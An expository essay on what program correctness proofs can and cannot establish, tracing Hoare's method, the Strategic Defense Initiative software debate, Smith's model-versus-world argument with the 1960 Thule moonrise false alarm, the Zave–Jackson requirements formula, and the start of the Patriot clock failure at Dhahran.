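# The limits of program correctness proofs, from missile defense software to AI

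## What a correctness proof is, and why missile defense raised the question

A correctness proof is a mathematical proof that every run of a computer program satisfies a formal statement of what the program must do. This statement is called the specification, and producing such proofs is called program verification, or formal verification. The field developed in the 1960s around very small programs. In the mid-1980s the United States began to plan a defense against nuclear missiles that computers would have to run with almost no human help, and computer scientists disagreed about whether a proof could make its software trustworthy. Part of the disagreement was practical, since nobody had proved the correctness of a program nearly that large. The rest was about what a proof of such software would mean, and that part now bears on proposals to prove that AI systems are safe.

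### Programs, specifications and triples

A program can be treated as a text made of commands that change the values of named variables. The command `x := x + 1`, for example, replaces the value of `x` with a value one higher. In 1969 the British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact way to state what such a text achieves. In its modern form the notation is

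`{P} C {Q}`

where `C` is the program, `P` (the precondition) is a condition on the variables before `C` starts, and `Q` (the postcondition) is a condition on them after it ends. This is a Hoare triple. It means that if `P` is true when `C` starts, and `C` finishes, then `Q` is true at the end. So `{x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}` is a true triple, and the same triple with 5 in place of 4 is false. `P` and `Q` together are the specification.

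Because of the condition "and `C` finishes", a program that loops forever satisfies every triple. It never reaches an end at which `Q` could be false. Guaranteeing a result requires a separate proof that the program stops.

### A small proof in full

Suppose a machine can add but not multiply, and someone wants the product of `m` and `n`. This program adds `m` to a running total `p`, and uses `i` to count the additions:

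```
p := 0;
i := 0;
while i < n do
    p := p + m;
    i := i + 1
```

With `m` = 7 and `n` = 3, the total goes 0, 7, 14, 21, and then the loop stops. The specification is `{n ≥ 0} C {p = m × n}`, where all values are whole numbers.

The loop is the only difficulty. The number of passes depends on `n`, so nobody can follow the program through by hand for every `n` there is. The way round this is to find a statement that is true before the first pass and that each pass leaves true, however many passes there are. Such a statement is a loop invariant. Here it is

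`p = m × i` and `i ≤ n`

or in words, the total so far is `m` times the number of additions so far, and there have not been too many additions. The proof has four steps.

1. **The invariant holds at the start.** The first two commands set `p` and `i` to 0. Since 0 = `m` × 0, and the precondition guarantees 0 ≤ `n`, both halves are true.
2. **Each pass preserves it.** Hoare's rule for assignment works backward: for a condition to hold after `x := e`, the same condition with `e` written in place of `x` must hold before. The invariant has to hold after `i := i + 1`, so before that command `p = m × (i + 1)` and `i + 1 ≤ n` must hold. Going back over `p := p + m` in the same way, the pass must begin with `p + m = m × (i + 1)` and `i + 1 ≤ n`. It does. The invariant supplies `p = m × i`, and adding `m` to both sides gives the equation. The machine enters the loop only when `i < n`, and for whole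 numbers that is the same as `i + 1 ≤ n`.
3. **The invariant gives the answer at the end.** The loop stops only when `i < n` is false. Together with `i ≤ n` this leaves `i = n`, and putting `n` for `i` in the invariant gives `p = m × n`.
4. **The loop does end.** The quantity `n − i` is a whole number, the invariant keeps it from going below zero, and each pass lowers it by one. So there are exactly `n` passes.

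Hoare's own example was a two-line program that divides by repeated subtraction. Its formal proof takes twelve numbered steps and does not show that the program eventually stops, which his rules could not prove. He called such proofs "excessively tedious", and people in the field expected early on that computers would do much of the work. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows the rules of logic.

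The proof is tedious, but its four steps hold for every `m` and every `n` from zero up. If each number takes 32 bits, there are about 18 quintillion pairs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need more than five centuries to try them all. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy (1985) compared the usual practice of trying a program on examples to verifying a theorem by substituting numbers. He wanted programmers to write a proof, let a computer check it, and repair the proof or the program wherever the check failed.

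A correctness proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. The program `m := 0; n := 0; p := 0` satisfies `{n ≥ 0} C {p = m × n}`, a specification meant for multiplication, because 0 = 0 × 0. The program is useless, but the specification allows it because it doesn't require `m` and `n` to keep their original values. A proof checker would accept the proof because its logic is valid.

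### What the proof depends on

The argument above also used ordinary arithmetic, which has no largest number. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, so Hoare considered a toy machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and three ways its designer might handle a sum that is too large. When such a machine computes 2 × 3 by repeated addition, the result depends on the design. If overflow halts the program, there is no answer. If the machine stays at its largest number, the answer is 3. If it wraps around to zero after 3, the answer is 2. Hoare chose his basic axioms of arithmetic to hold under all three designs, so the check of the loop invariant works for each of them. But the `×` in the conclusion then stands for the machine's multiplication, which differs from ordinary multiplication.

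In computer science, a proof's trusted base is everything the proof depends on but does not establish. Hoare said explicitly that his method needed one. A compiler, itself a program, translates the programmer's text into instructions for a particular machine. Hoare's rules reliably predict the result only if the compiler and the hardware conform to the axioms used in the proof. He thought people might eventually prove this conformity too, from axioms describing the circuits, and that confidence would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

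Twenty years later, McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, listed more things that can still go wrong after a successful proof. The machine may break, the manual may describe it incorrectly, or the compiler or proof checker may be wrong. This did not especially worry him, and he remarked that everyone would be much better off if programs usually failed because of machine faults. Verifiers can also reduce what they must take on trust by proving parts of it correct, starting with the compiler, but they cannot eliminate it, because some physical device has to run the program and some person or program has to check the proof.

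McCarthy also lists the possibility that the specification may not describe what the customer wanted, which is a different kind of problem because a better compiler can't fix it.

### Where the method came from

One of the oldest proofs of this kind concerns a routine that computes factorials (1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to `n`) by repeated addition. Alan Turing presented it at Cambridge in June 1949, in a paper that Xavier Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?* Turing compared checking a program to checking a long sum. Someone who has only the final total must redo the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries, but the total of each column makes it possible to check the columns one at a time. Turing therefore proposed that the programmer write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, together with a quantity that keeps falling until the machine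 stops. Others rediscovered the idea in the 1960s. McCarthy published a method for programs that call themselves early in the decade, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur described an informal technique in 1966, and in 1967 the American Robert Floyd attached assertions to flowcharts and worked out exactly what has to be checked between one assertion and the next. Hoare then applied Floyd's treatment to program texts. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) recalled that his model was Euclid, who had based the measurement of land on axioms.

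Hoare's 1969 paper opens by claiming that programming is an exact science, because all the consequences of executing a program in any given environment can in principle be deduced from its text. At the end of the 1980s, an angry quarrel broke out over what "consequences" could mean once the program runs on a physical machine. The paper also lists a crashed aeroplane, a collapsed building and a world war among the possible results of a programming error.

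### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, President Ronald Reagan (1983) called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Until then, the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. Reagan wanted a way to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. He acknowledged that this might take until the end of the century or longer, and ordered a plan for the research. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the press called Star Wars.

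More than fifty scientists and engineers, led by James C. Fletcher, a former head of NASA, studied whether it could be done. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) summarizes their findings, which were optimistic. The largest attack they considered had over 3,000 missiles launched at once, carrying over 30,000 warheads, and a single future missile might release hundreds of decoys as well. No single weapon would stop all that, so the study proposed layers: some weapons would strike missiles as they climbed, others would strike warheads coasting through space, and the last would strike whatever came back into the atmosphere. Three layers that each let through 10 percent would together let through one warhead in a thousand. (That multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. An error in software common to all of them would undo it.)

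Battle management software would coordinate the layers of the defense. It would track missiles, assign weapons to targets and direct fire, and it would have to recalculate the assignments after every significant change in the battle. The sensors would report everything in view, and any object that the software could not readily classify as harmless would go into a file that the study calls "the representation of the total battle situation". The Fletcher team expected the software to be harder to develop than the hardware. They estimated that it would take on the order of 10 million lines of code, and said that it would have to operate "reliably, safely, and predictably".

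The system would also have to work with hardly any human help. Alan Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, pointed out that hitting missiles while their engines still burned meant acting within about 90 seconds of a detected launch, which left virtually no time for national leaders to make a decision. Engineers could test parts of the system and run simulations, but a realistic test of the whole would have required a nuclear war. Congress was uneasy enough to ask its advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study the program, including whether its software requirements could be met.

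Large programs normally become reliable through use, as they fail and people fix them. Missile defense software would have to work the first time, in conditions nobody can stage, so confidence in it would need another basis. A proof that covers every case in advance seems to provide one. The software engineer David Parnas considered this idea in one of the essays in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), which he submitted when he resigned from the missile defense program's panel on battle management computing. The proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines, and verification specialists considered 500 lines large. The missile defense software was expected to run to 10 million lines, some 20,000 times as many.

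The gap was perhaps a little narrower than Parnas's figure suggests. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) noted that recent papers had reported proofs for small operating systems and compilers. Borning also counted simple compilers among the successes, though he thought proofs were well beyond reach for programs as complex as those that analyze satellite data in real time. Better tools can extend proofs to larger programs. The lasting dispute is over what a proof would be worth if size were no obstacle, and it involves three questions.

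- **Does the specification match what people wanted?** What people want from a system is an effect in the world, its requirement: warheads destroyed, say, and no shots fired when there is no attack. In the multiplication program one forgotten clause was enough to separate the two. For missile defense, somebody would have had to set down in advance the right response to an attack that no one had ever seen.
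- **Does the model fit the world?** A model is the simplified description of part of the world in whose terms people write a program and its specification. The battle file is part of such a model. A theorem about how the software handles an entry marked "warhead" holds equally well when the object in the sky is a decoy.
- **Does the proof cover the running machine?** Hoare's rules apply to a text in a formally defined language. The Fletcher team's computers would have had to run for ten years without maintenance, some of them in orbit, where a single stray particle can change a stored bit.

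## Smith's argument: a proof links a program to a model, not to the world

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, held in Budapest in the summer of 1985 at the fifth congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. He worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and at Stanford. He asked the physicians whether everyone could sleep more easily if somebody managed to prove correct all the programs that decide whether an attack is under way. His answer was no, for reasons he thought anyone could understand, and he began by describing a false alarm.

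### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated what Smith calls "a large contingent of Soviet missiles". The radar was picking up its own signals reflected from the moon, which had just risen. Smith writes that the officers who conferred about the warning used common sense and judged it false, since relations with Moscow were fairly calm, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. Smith took the story from a book about computers that relied on newspaper reports.

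Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified US Air Defense Command history of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, confirms the core of this account. Ray writes that the radar sent out two flat fans of beams, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7. The moon entered the lower fan and, twenty minutes later, the upper one. This set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, at the command center in Colorado. The system's computers should also have calculated where the missiles would land, but they predicted no impacts, so the staff treated the alarm as false. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, later prepared a secret study of the whole warning system. That study, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports the same missing impact points and adds that the Strategic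 Air Command, which ran the bombers, also judged the alarm false.

Other details remain uncertain. In *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press report from the early 1960s, the moon causes a false signal of a single missile. Time's *Television Actuals*, about a program that re-created the night, describes more than a hundred objects on the screens. Borning repeats a claim that the system gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 percent. The physicist David Wright compared several versions in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and found that the officers are calm in some and close to panic in others. Neither official history gives a number of missiles, so Smith's "large contingent" is doubtful.

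His argument doesn't need it. Two facts in Ray's history matter more. The first is that the Air Force's formal requirement for the system, issued in November 1957, included rejecting false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The planners had therefore thought about natural objects in the sky but had missed the moon, which was some eighty times farther away than the radar's estimated range. The second is how people caught the mistake. Smith credits their sense of the political situation, but according to both official histories the deciding clue came from the machine itself, since a ballistic missile has to come down somewhere and the moon doesn't.

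NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, recorded in its own history that Thule had begun limited operation on 30 September, five days before the alarm. The site also lacked a tracking radar, which would have helped to rule out false alarms, because the budget did not cover one. Engineers soon found a way to keep the moon's echoes out of the computer. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas then caused false alarms, and after those were fixed, orbiting satellites and satellite fragments caused more. Ray describes a separate fix for each, the last in July 1961.

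### Computer, model and world

Nobody had proved the Thule software correct. To find out whether a proof would have made any difference, Smith looked at how people settle on a description of a problem before they write a program. Someone who designs a system for giving drugs has to describe the patient, the drug and the rate at which the body absorbs it. That rate might be proportional to the patient's weight or skin area, or depend in a more complicated way on factors such as age and sex. The description leaves out details considered irrelevant, such as the patient's taste in music. Designers of automatic traffic lights describe how long vehicles take to cross a junction and how much metal they contain, since the detectors under the road respond to metal. Cyclists get stuck at these lights because a bicycle has too little iron in it, and Smith once saw the lights change while a tractor was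 still halfway across.

Descriptions of this kind are models, and a model has to leave out nearly everything. Smith did not count this as a defect, because anyone who had to take in everything about a situation before thinking about it would never act. But an action affects the real situation, including whatever the model left out, as when the drug goes into an actual patient. Smith complained that some theorists treated computers as pure mathematical abstractions, when one of the most important facts about them is that "we plug them in".

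He drew a diagram with the computer on the left, the world on the right, and the model between them:

```
COMPUTER  <------>  MODEL  <------>  WORLD
```

Model theory is logic's well-developed theory of the link on the left, between computer and model. It studies which sentences of a formal language are true in which mathematical structures. For example, the sentence "some number is at least as large as every number" is true of Hoare's toy machine, whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, but false of the ordinary whole numbers. Model theory can establish both facts, but not which structure better describes an actual computer. Smith observed that logicians had never meant it to explain how models correspond to the things they model, though its name might suggest that. Program verification grew out of this tradition and uses its techniques.

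Smith said there was no theory of the link between model and world "at this point in intellectual history". One reason he gave is that logicians developed their methods for mathematics, whose subject matter already consists of abstract structures, so the gap hardly arises. It does arise in physics, where people have wondered for centuries why mathematics fits matter so well, but formal methods don't answer that question either. Researchers also disagreed about what a theory of the link would look like and whether it could be formal.

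An invented warning program, far simpler than anything at Thule, makes the consequence easier to see. Suppose its designers assume that every object the radar detects is exactly one of three things: a missile, a meteor or an aurora. They have reliable tests for meteors and auroras, and they write:

```
if meteor or aurora then alarm := 0
else alarm := 1
```

The specification requires `alarm` to equal 1 if the object is a missile and 0 otherwise. The proof has two cases. If the object is a meteor or an aurora, the program sets `alarm` to 0, which is correct because the object isn't a missile. If it is neither, only a missile is left, and the program correctly sets `alarm` to 1.

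When the moon rises, the alarm goes off, because the moon is neither a meteor nor an aurora. The proof is logically valid, and rechecking it would not reveal the problem, because the moon appears nowhere in the program, the specification or the proof. Smith saw "no reason to believe" that anyone would have noticed the problem in the real system in 1960, even with a formal specification and a completed proof.

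### What a specification leaves out

The fatal assumption in the invented program is visible, so a careful reader might object to it. Smith doubted that people could usually write down their assumptions. He asked his audience to imagine ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier, under a contract precise enough that they would be happy with anything that met it. A first draft might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, power use of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under $100 and a volume of half a cubic meter. A cold plastic bag could meet those terms. So could a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton, or one that throws projectiles across the kitchen when the door opens. Buyers rely on hundreds of properties that they would never think to list.

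A contract can also rule out working refrigerators. Suppose one customer puts a switched-on toaster inside and complains that the temperature is wrong. Others run the refrigerator upside down, take it into outer space, spin it at 10,000 revolutions per minute or unplug it. Everybody would blame the customers, but the refrigerators would still violate a contract that required 3 to 6 degrees without exceptions. To add the exceptions, the contract's author would have to describe proper use, which means modelling the kitchen and the customer as well as the appliance. People get by with incomplete contracts because they read them with common sense, which Smith noted that computer programs in 1985 did not have.

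His other main example involves only numbers, not the physical world. Someone wants a program that factors a number `C` into two numbers `A` and `B`, and writes it to try one pair after another until a pair works.

1. **The specification is `A × B = C`.** The programmer proves that the program meets it, then tries the program on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The answer is 1 and 14. In fact the program will answer 1 and `C` every time, and the proof is perfectly sound.
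2. **The programmer adds that neither `A` nor `B` may be 1.** The next version of the program might answer −1 and −14. Their product is 14 and neither of them is 1, so this meets the new specification too.
3. **The programmer requires both numbers to be greater than 1.** Smith's own telling stops at −1 and −14, but this is the obvious next repair. It gives 2 and 7 for 14. For 13, or any other prime number, no such pair exists, and the specification has become impossible to meet.

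A program that searches forever for factors of 13 satisfies its Hoare triple, as every endless program does, so a programmer could still prove the triple. But a programmer who tried to prove that the program always stops would fail at the primes, and would have to decide what the program should do with them.

Smith readily agreed that trying to construct a proof helps people find bugs, because it makes them spell out the model behind both program and specification. Many simple bugs come from vagueness about that model. In his view, the finished proof doesn't identify these bugs, but people often find them while working on it. He welcomed anything that removed errors and raised confidence, but he objected to what people called the result.

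### Relative consistency

Smith compared a specification and its program to two descriptions of a milk round. The specification might require one delivery to each store by the shortest total route. The program would be a list of directions, such as to drive four blocks north, turn right, and stop at the grocery on the corner. A correctness proof shows that anyone who follows the directions will meet the specification. It therefore compares two texts that people wrote in terms of the same model. If the texts disagree, the mathematics can't show which one is wrong, and in practice people adjust both until they agree.

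Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" and to give up the word "correctness", which he called "somewhere between misleading and immoral". (Logicians already used "relative consistency" to mean that one theory is free of contradiction if another is.) He worried that outsiders, such as a general or a member of Congress, would naturally take a proof that a program is correct to mean that the program will do the right thing.

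Whether a program does the right thing depends on whose intentions it is judged by. Smith imagined a chain of instructions in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defense, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar signals. At the end of the chain, a technician has orders to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a particular wire. A proof could show that the program responds to that difference as ordered.

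Human operators have the same effect on specifications. Mathematicians can't prove much about what an operator will do, so designers usually specify how the machine must respond to each thing the operator might do. They then end up proving that the system will raise a certain line by 3 volts, when everyone wanted to know whether it would launch a missile only if the attack was real.

Smith's new name perhaps understates what a proof can do. He called program and specification "two formal objects of an extremely similar sort", which isn't quite fair to the multiplication program in Hoare's style. Its specification, `p = m × n`, is a single line that a schoolchild can read, while the program is a loop that could run a billion times, so we learn a good deal from a proof that the two always agree. Smith's description fits better when the specification is long and complicated, as he said specifications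 tend to be, and as one for battle management software would surely have been.

The name never replaced "correctness", but the idea has lasted. The blogger egdaylight connects Smith's paper with a column by Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, who wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She also said that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

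### Reliable people and correct programs

Smith thought nobody would accept a program, proved or not, without a trial where it would run, and he called a proof "at best added insurance". Thule shows the value of such a trial, since the problem with the moon appeared in the first week of operation and the engineers dealt with it. Learning this way requires sensors good enough to show that something has gone wrong, people able to rethink the model, and mistakes small enough to recover from, which a missile defense could not count on.

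Smith argued that simulation, the natural substitute for a real trial, tests only the link between computer and model. The people who build a simulated battle consult a model to decide what to include. If they forget the moon, a program with no provision for it will pass every run. Recordings of real radar echoes would make the simulation a little more realistic, but they would include only what the radar had already detected.

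Smith then pointed out that nobody expects people to be correct in the way programmers expect programs to be. We call particular actions correct or incorrect, but we judge people by whether they are reliable, which for Smith meant experienced and capable of good judgment. He imagined a soldier sent to war with instructions to obey his commander, help his fellow soldiers and do his country honor. If the commander orders a massacre, the soldier can be court-martialed for carrying it out. Armies know that instructions are incomplete and that the assumptions behind them sometimes fail, so they hold soldiers responsible for recognizing such cases.

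Smith said that nobody knew what human responsibility consists of, and that the artificial intelligence of 1985 was about as close to it as mosquitoes are to flying to the moon, though he didn't claim that building responsibility into a machine was impossible in principle. A responsible machine would still make mistakes, as responsible people do, because it too would have to reason from models that leave things out. Smith returned to the question of machine judgment decades later, in a book on AI.

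Smith mentioned two later false alarms that help show what human judgment contributed. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens displayed simulated data as a full-scale Soviet attack. Smith repeated the usual explanation, that an operator had mounted a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, corrects this. Test software had sent its simulated attack to the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his people could not reproduce the failure. A faulty 46-cent chip caused the second false alarm, on 3 June 1980. Borning explains that a NORAD computer constantly sent filler messages to test its lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits began to replace the zeros,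 and about a hundred bomber crews were ordered to start their engines.

In each case the people on duty noticed conflicting information. In 1960 the highest level of alarm came with no predicted impacts. In 1979 the other warning systems showed no launches. In 1980 NORAD, where the data supposedly came from, saw no attack, and the displays at different command posts contradicted one another. A program could make comparisons like these if its designers had anticipated them, but the officers could make them without that preparation, given enough time. The 1979 alert lasted six minutes and the 1980 alert a little over three. A defense that had to hit missiles within about 90 seconds of launch would have allowed less time than either alert lasted.

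Smith said people should be uneasy about plans for a machine to decide in a few seconds whether to annihilate Europe, and about plans for a human to decide it that quickly, for much the same reasons. People and machines both reason from partial models, but people, given time, can notice that a model no longer fits. He therefore suggested that arms treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

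### The argument in steps

Smith wrote for a general audience and never set his reasoning out formally. It comes to something like this.

1. People write a program and its specification in terms of a model of some part of the world.
2. A correctness proof shows that the program satisfies the specification, with both understood in terms of that model. It does not show that the model fits the world.
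3. Every model leaves things out, and has to if anyone is to use it.
4. The running system acts on the world itself, so something that the model leaves out can determine whether the system does what people want.
5. No formal method guarantees that a given model includes everything that matters.
6. Therefore a correctness proof does not, by itself, guarantee that the system will do what people want.

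The factoring example supports the same conclusion more simply. A model of whole numbers includes everything the programmer needed, but the specification still did not express what the programmer wanted.

The conclusion in step 6 is the weak reading of Smith, that a proof alone is never enough and people also need some reason to believe that the model fits and that the specification matches their intentions. The premises support this reading well. But parts of the paper invite a stronger one, that no proof can ever assure anyone about a real system, no matter what other evidence accompanies it. Smith writes that reasoning cannot "be guaranteed to be correct" because it rests on partial models, and he ends by predicting that "there will always be another moon-rise".

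The strong reading also requires that nobody can ever have good grounds for thinking a model adequate, which doesn't follow from the fact that models are partial. A model of traffic that leaves out the tempers of taxi drivers may still work well. Smith himself says that the model at Thule failed because it was wrong in a way that was "crucial and relevant", whereas every model is wrong in countless ways that are neither. He also thought that some subjects are much better suited to modelling than others. Following the computer scientist Terry Winograd, he called these subjects systematic domains, and his examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport. Telephone companies can model the connections between callers very well, but not what the callers will say.

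If "assure" means to make absolutely certain, the strong reading is true, but it is equally true of bridges, airline pilots and software that has run for twenty years without a fault, so it gives no special reason to distrust proofs. If "assure" means to give enough confidence to act on, the answer depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

The weak reading is enough to support Smith's conclusion about missile defense. A proof would need to be backed by good evidence about the model, and the best evidence comes from use, which was impossible in this case. The subject was also highly unsystematic. Smith counted anything involving deliberate human action among the hardest things to model, and here the humans would be an enemy looking for whatever the designers had left out.

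A defender of verification can accept all of this and still ask why the proof can't include the missing facts about the world. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin replied directly to Smith along these lines in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), which takes up the moonrise at Thule as its first example.

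## The reply that a proof can include assumptions about the world

A proof can include premises about the world. If a radar program works properly only when every echo comes from a missile or a meteor, somebody can add that condition to the specification and try to prove from the two together that the alarm will go off only for missiles. This method is probably the best answer to Smith, whose diagram leaves the world beyond the reach of proof, because it brings in as much of the world as people can describe. McCarthy had worked out most of the method by 1989.

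### McCarthy's control tower

In his unpublished draft of that year, McCarthy borrowed a distinction from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied what people do by speaking. Commanding someone to leave is an illocutionary act, which depends on what the speaker says. Getting the person to leave is a perlocutionary act, which depends on the words' effect. McCarthy wanted programs that deal with the world to have both an illocutionary specification, which relates a program's inputs to its outputs, and a perlocutionary specification, which describes what the outputs are supposed to bring about.

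His example was a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It can detect requests to land, whether an airplane has landed and cleared the runway, whether one airplane is too close to the next, and whether a pilot has properly acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or tell him to slow down or follow another airplane. Its illocutionary specification covers which instructions it gives in response to which signals. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question that depends only on the program's text and the properties of the programming language.

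The perlocutionary specification is that the airplanes land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound airplanes, and every airplane using the system. McCarthy conceded that without a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes, nobody could prove that the program meets this specification. With such a theory, somebody might prove that a program that meets its illocutionary specification also meets the perlocutionary one. Program verification would then be "just another branch of applied mathematics", with the same philosophical problems as the other branches.

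A proof about software can reasonably include assumptions about the world, just as a calculation of the load on a bridge relies on a theory of steel. But engineers have tested that theory for generations, and there is no similarly tested theory of how pilots behave.

McCarthy also drew this distinction, under plainer names, in a paper he did circulate. In *Elephant 2000*, McCarthy (1990) proposed a programming language based on speech acts, whose programs could have "input-output" specifications and "accomplishment" specifications. Accomplishment specifications concern what a program accomplishes in the world.

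### Environment, specification, requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, both software requirements researchers, gave the idea its standard form in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave has since summed up part of its message by saying that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, accordingly defined a requirement as a condition on the environment, and a specification as a restricted kind of requirement that tells programmers enough to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

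The relation between them fits on one line:

`E, S ⊢ R`

`E` stands for the environment assumptions, `S` for the specification and `R` for the requirement, and `⊢` means that `R` can be proved from what is to its left. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. An ordinary correctness proof shows that the program satisfies `S`. Combined with a proof of `R` from `E` and `S`, it shows that the program brings about `R` in a world where `E` is true.

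A stripped-down version of McCarthy's control tower shows how this works. Let `R` be that no airplane ever lands on an occupied runway. Let `S` be that the program clears an airplane to land only if the sensor reports an empty runway and no earlier clearance is still waiting to be used. `E` has three parts:

- The sensor reports an empty runway only when the runway is empty.
- No airplane lands without a clearance.
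- Nothing except a landing airplane goes onto the runway.

Suppose an airplane lands. It had a clearance, by the second assumption. When the program gave that clearance, the sensor was reporting an empty runway, by `S`, so the runway really was empty, by the first assumption. No other airplane can have landed in the meantime, because no other clearance was outstanding. No truck can have driven on, by the third assumption. So the runway is empty when the airplane touches down, as `R` requires.

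Removing any of the three assumptions breaks the argument at an identifiable step. Without the third, for example, we cannot rule out the truck. This partly answers Smith's example of the refrigerator contract, whose author had no way to find out which of hundreds of unstated conditions mattered. Trying to prove `R` is a way to find out, because if the proof needs a fact about trucks, it can't be completed until someone supplies that fact.

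### The moon's echo as a false assumption

The false alarm at Thule makes a harder test, because the designers did not foresee its cause. A radar measures distance by sending out a short pulse of radio waves and timing the echo. The waves travel out and back at the speed of light, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by that speed. But the radar sends pulse after pulse, and nothing in a plain echo identifies the pulse that produced it. Suppose the program simply measures the delay from the latest pulse. To prove that it calculates the true distance, somebody needs this assumption:

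*Every echo returns before the radar sends the next pulse.*

The proof requires this assumption and takes one step. If the assumption holds, the latest pulse must have produced the echo, so the measured delay is the real delay.

ArmsNet, an online catalogue of military equipment, lists a rate of 27 pulses per second for the type of radar used at Thule. That is one pulse every 37 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to reach an object 5,550 kilometers away and return. FAS's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same type of radar a range of about 3,000 nautical miles, which is almost exactly the same distance. (The catalogue's figure may describe the radar after a modernization in 1971, so the sums below are an illustration and not a reconstruction of the night.)

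At its average distance of 384,400 kilometers, the moon returns an echo after 2.56 seconds. By then the radar has sent 69 more pulses, the last of them about 9 milliseconds before the echo arrives. A program that measures from the latest pulse therefore places the moon about 1,330 kilometers away. A slightly different distance would give a quite different answer, but never one above 5,550 kilometers, so every echo from the moon appears to come from inside the radar's range.

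How much this contributed to the real alarm is uncertain. In *BMEWS*, a memoir of his time as a radar technician at Thule, Gene McManus (1996) says that the angles and speeds of the returns did not fit a missile, and that there were so many returns that they overwhelmed the computers. His account is probably more reliable about the radar than about the command post, because he says the alarm closed the doors of the Cheyenne Mountain bunker, and excavation there did not begin until 1961.

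There is a good case that writing down the assumption would have helped. The assumption doesn't mention the moon, but it is a claim about *every* echo, and a reader who knew some radio astronomy could have refuted it at once, since the US Army had bounced radar signals off the moon in 1946. Smith's critics can fairly say that a proof of the right theorem would have given somebody a reason to ask for this knowledge.

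The first problem with this reply is that the assumption looks reasonable. An echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object as far away as the moon returns a signal tens of millions of times fainter than it would at the edge of the radar's range. An engineer could easily have approved the assumption for that reason, without considering that the moon itself is 3,500 kilometers wide.

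The other is that the assumption might never have been written down. Formal terms are connected to the world by what Zave and Jackson call designations. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo list of their definitions for students, explains these as informal descriptions of what the basic terms mean. Suppose the designers' notation includes a term for "the delay of an echo", designated as "the time since the pulse was sent". If they had only one pulse in mind, they would never notice that "the pulse" is ambiguous. The false assumption would be part of the vocabulary, and the proof would have no gap. This is a smaller version of Smith's problem, and no rule of logic catches it.

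McManus describes the engineers' repair, a device called the Moon Gater that shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half so that they ignored the moon's returns. Operators turned it on when they expected the moon to rise in front of the radar. It left the receivers slightly out of tune, and warning lights in the control room routinely turned yellow. The engineers could not make `E` true, because the moon would keep rising. Instead, they changed the machine so that `R` no longer depended on `E`.

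### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office report to Congress, traced the failure to the way the software handled time.

Once the Patriot's radar has detected a possible target, the software predicts where the target will appear next and looks only in a window around that point, called the range gate. The prediction uses the target's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second since the computer had last started, as a whole number, and the software converted this count into seconds using registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form.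 Cutting 0.1 off after 23 binary places loses about 0.0000000954, and that matches GAO's figures. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths, so the error was

`3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds`

and a Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the window would move:

| Hours running | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
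| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

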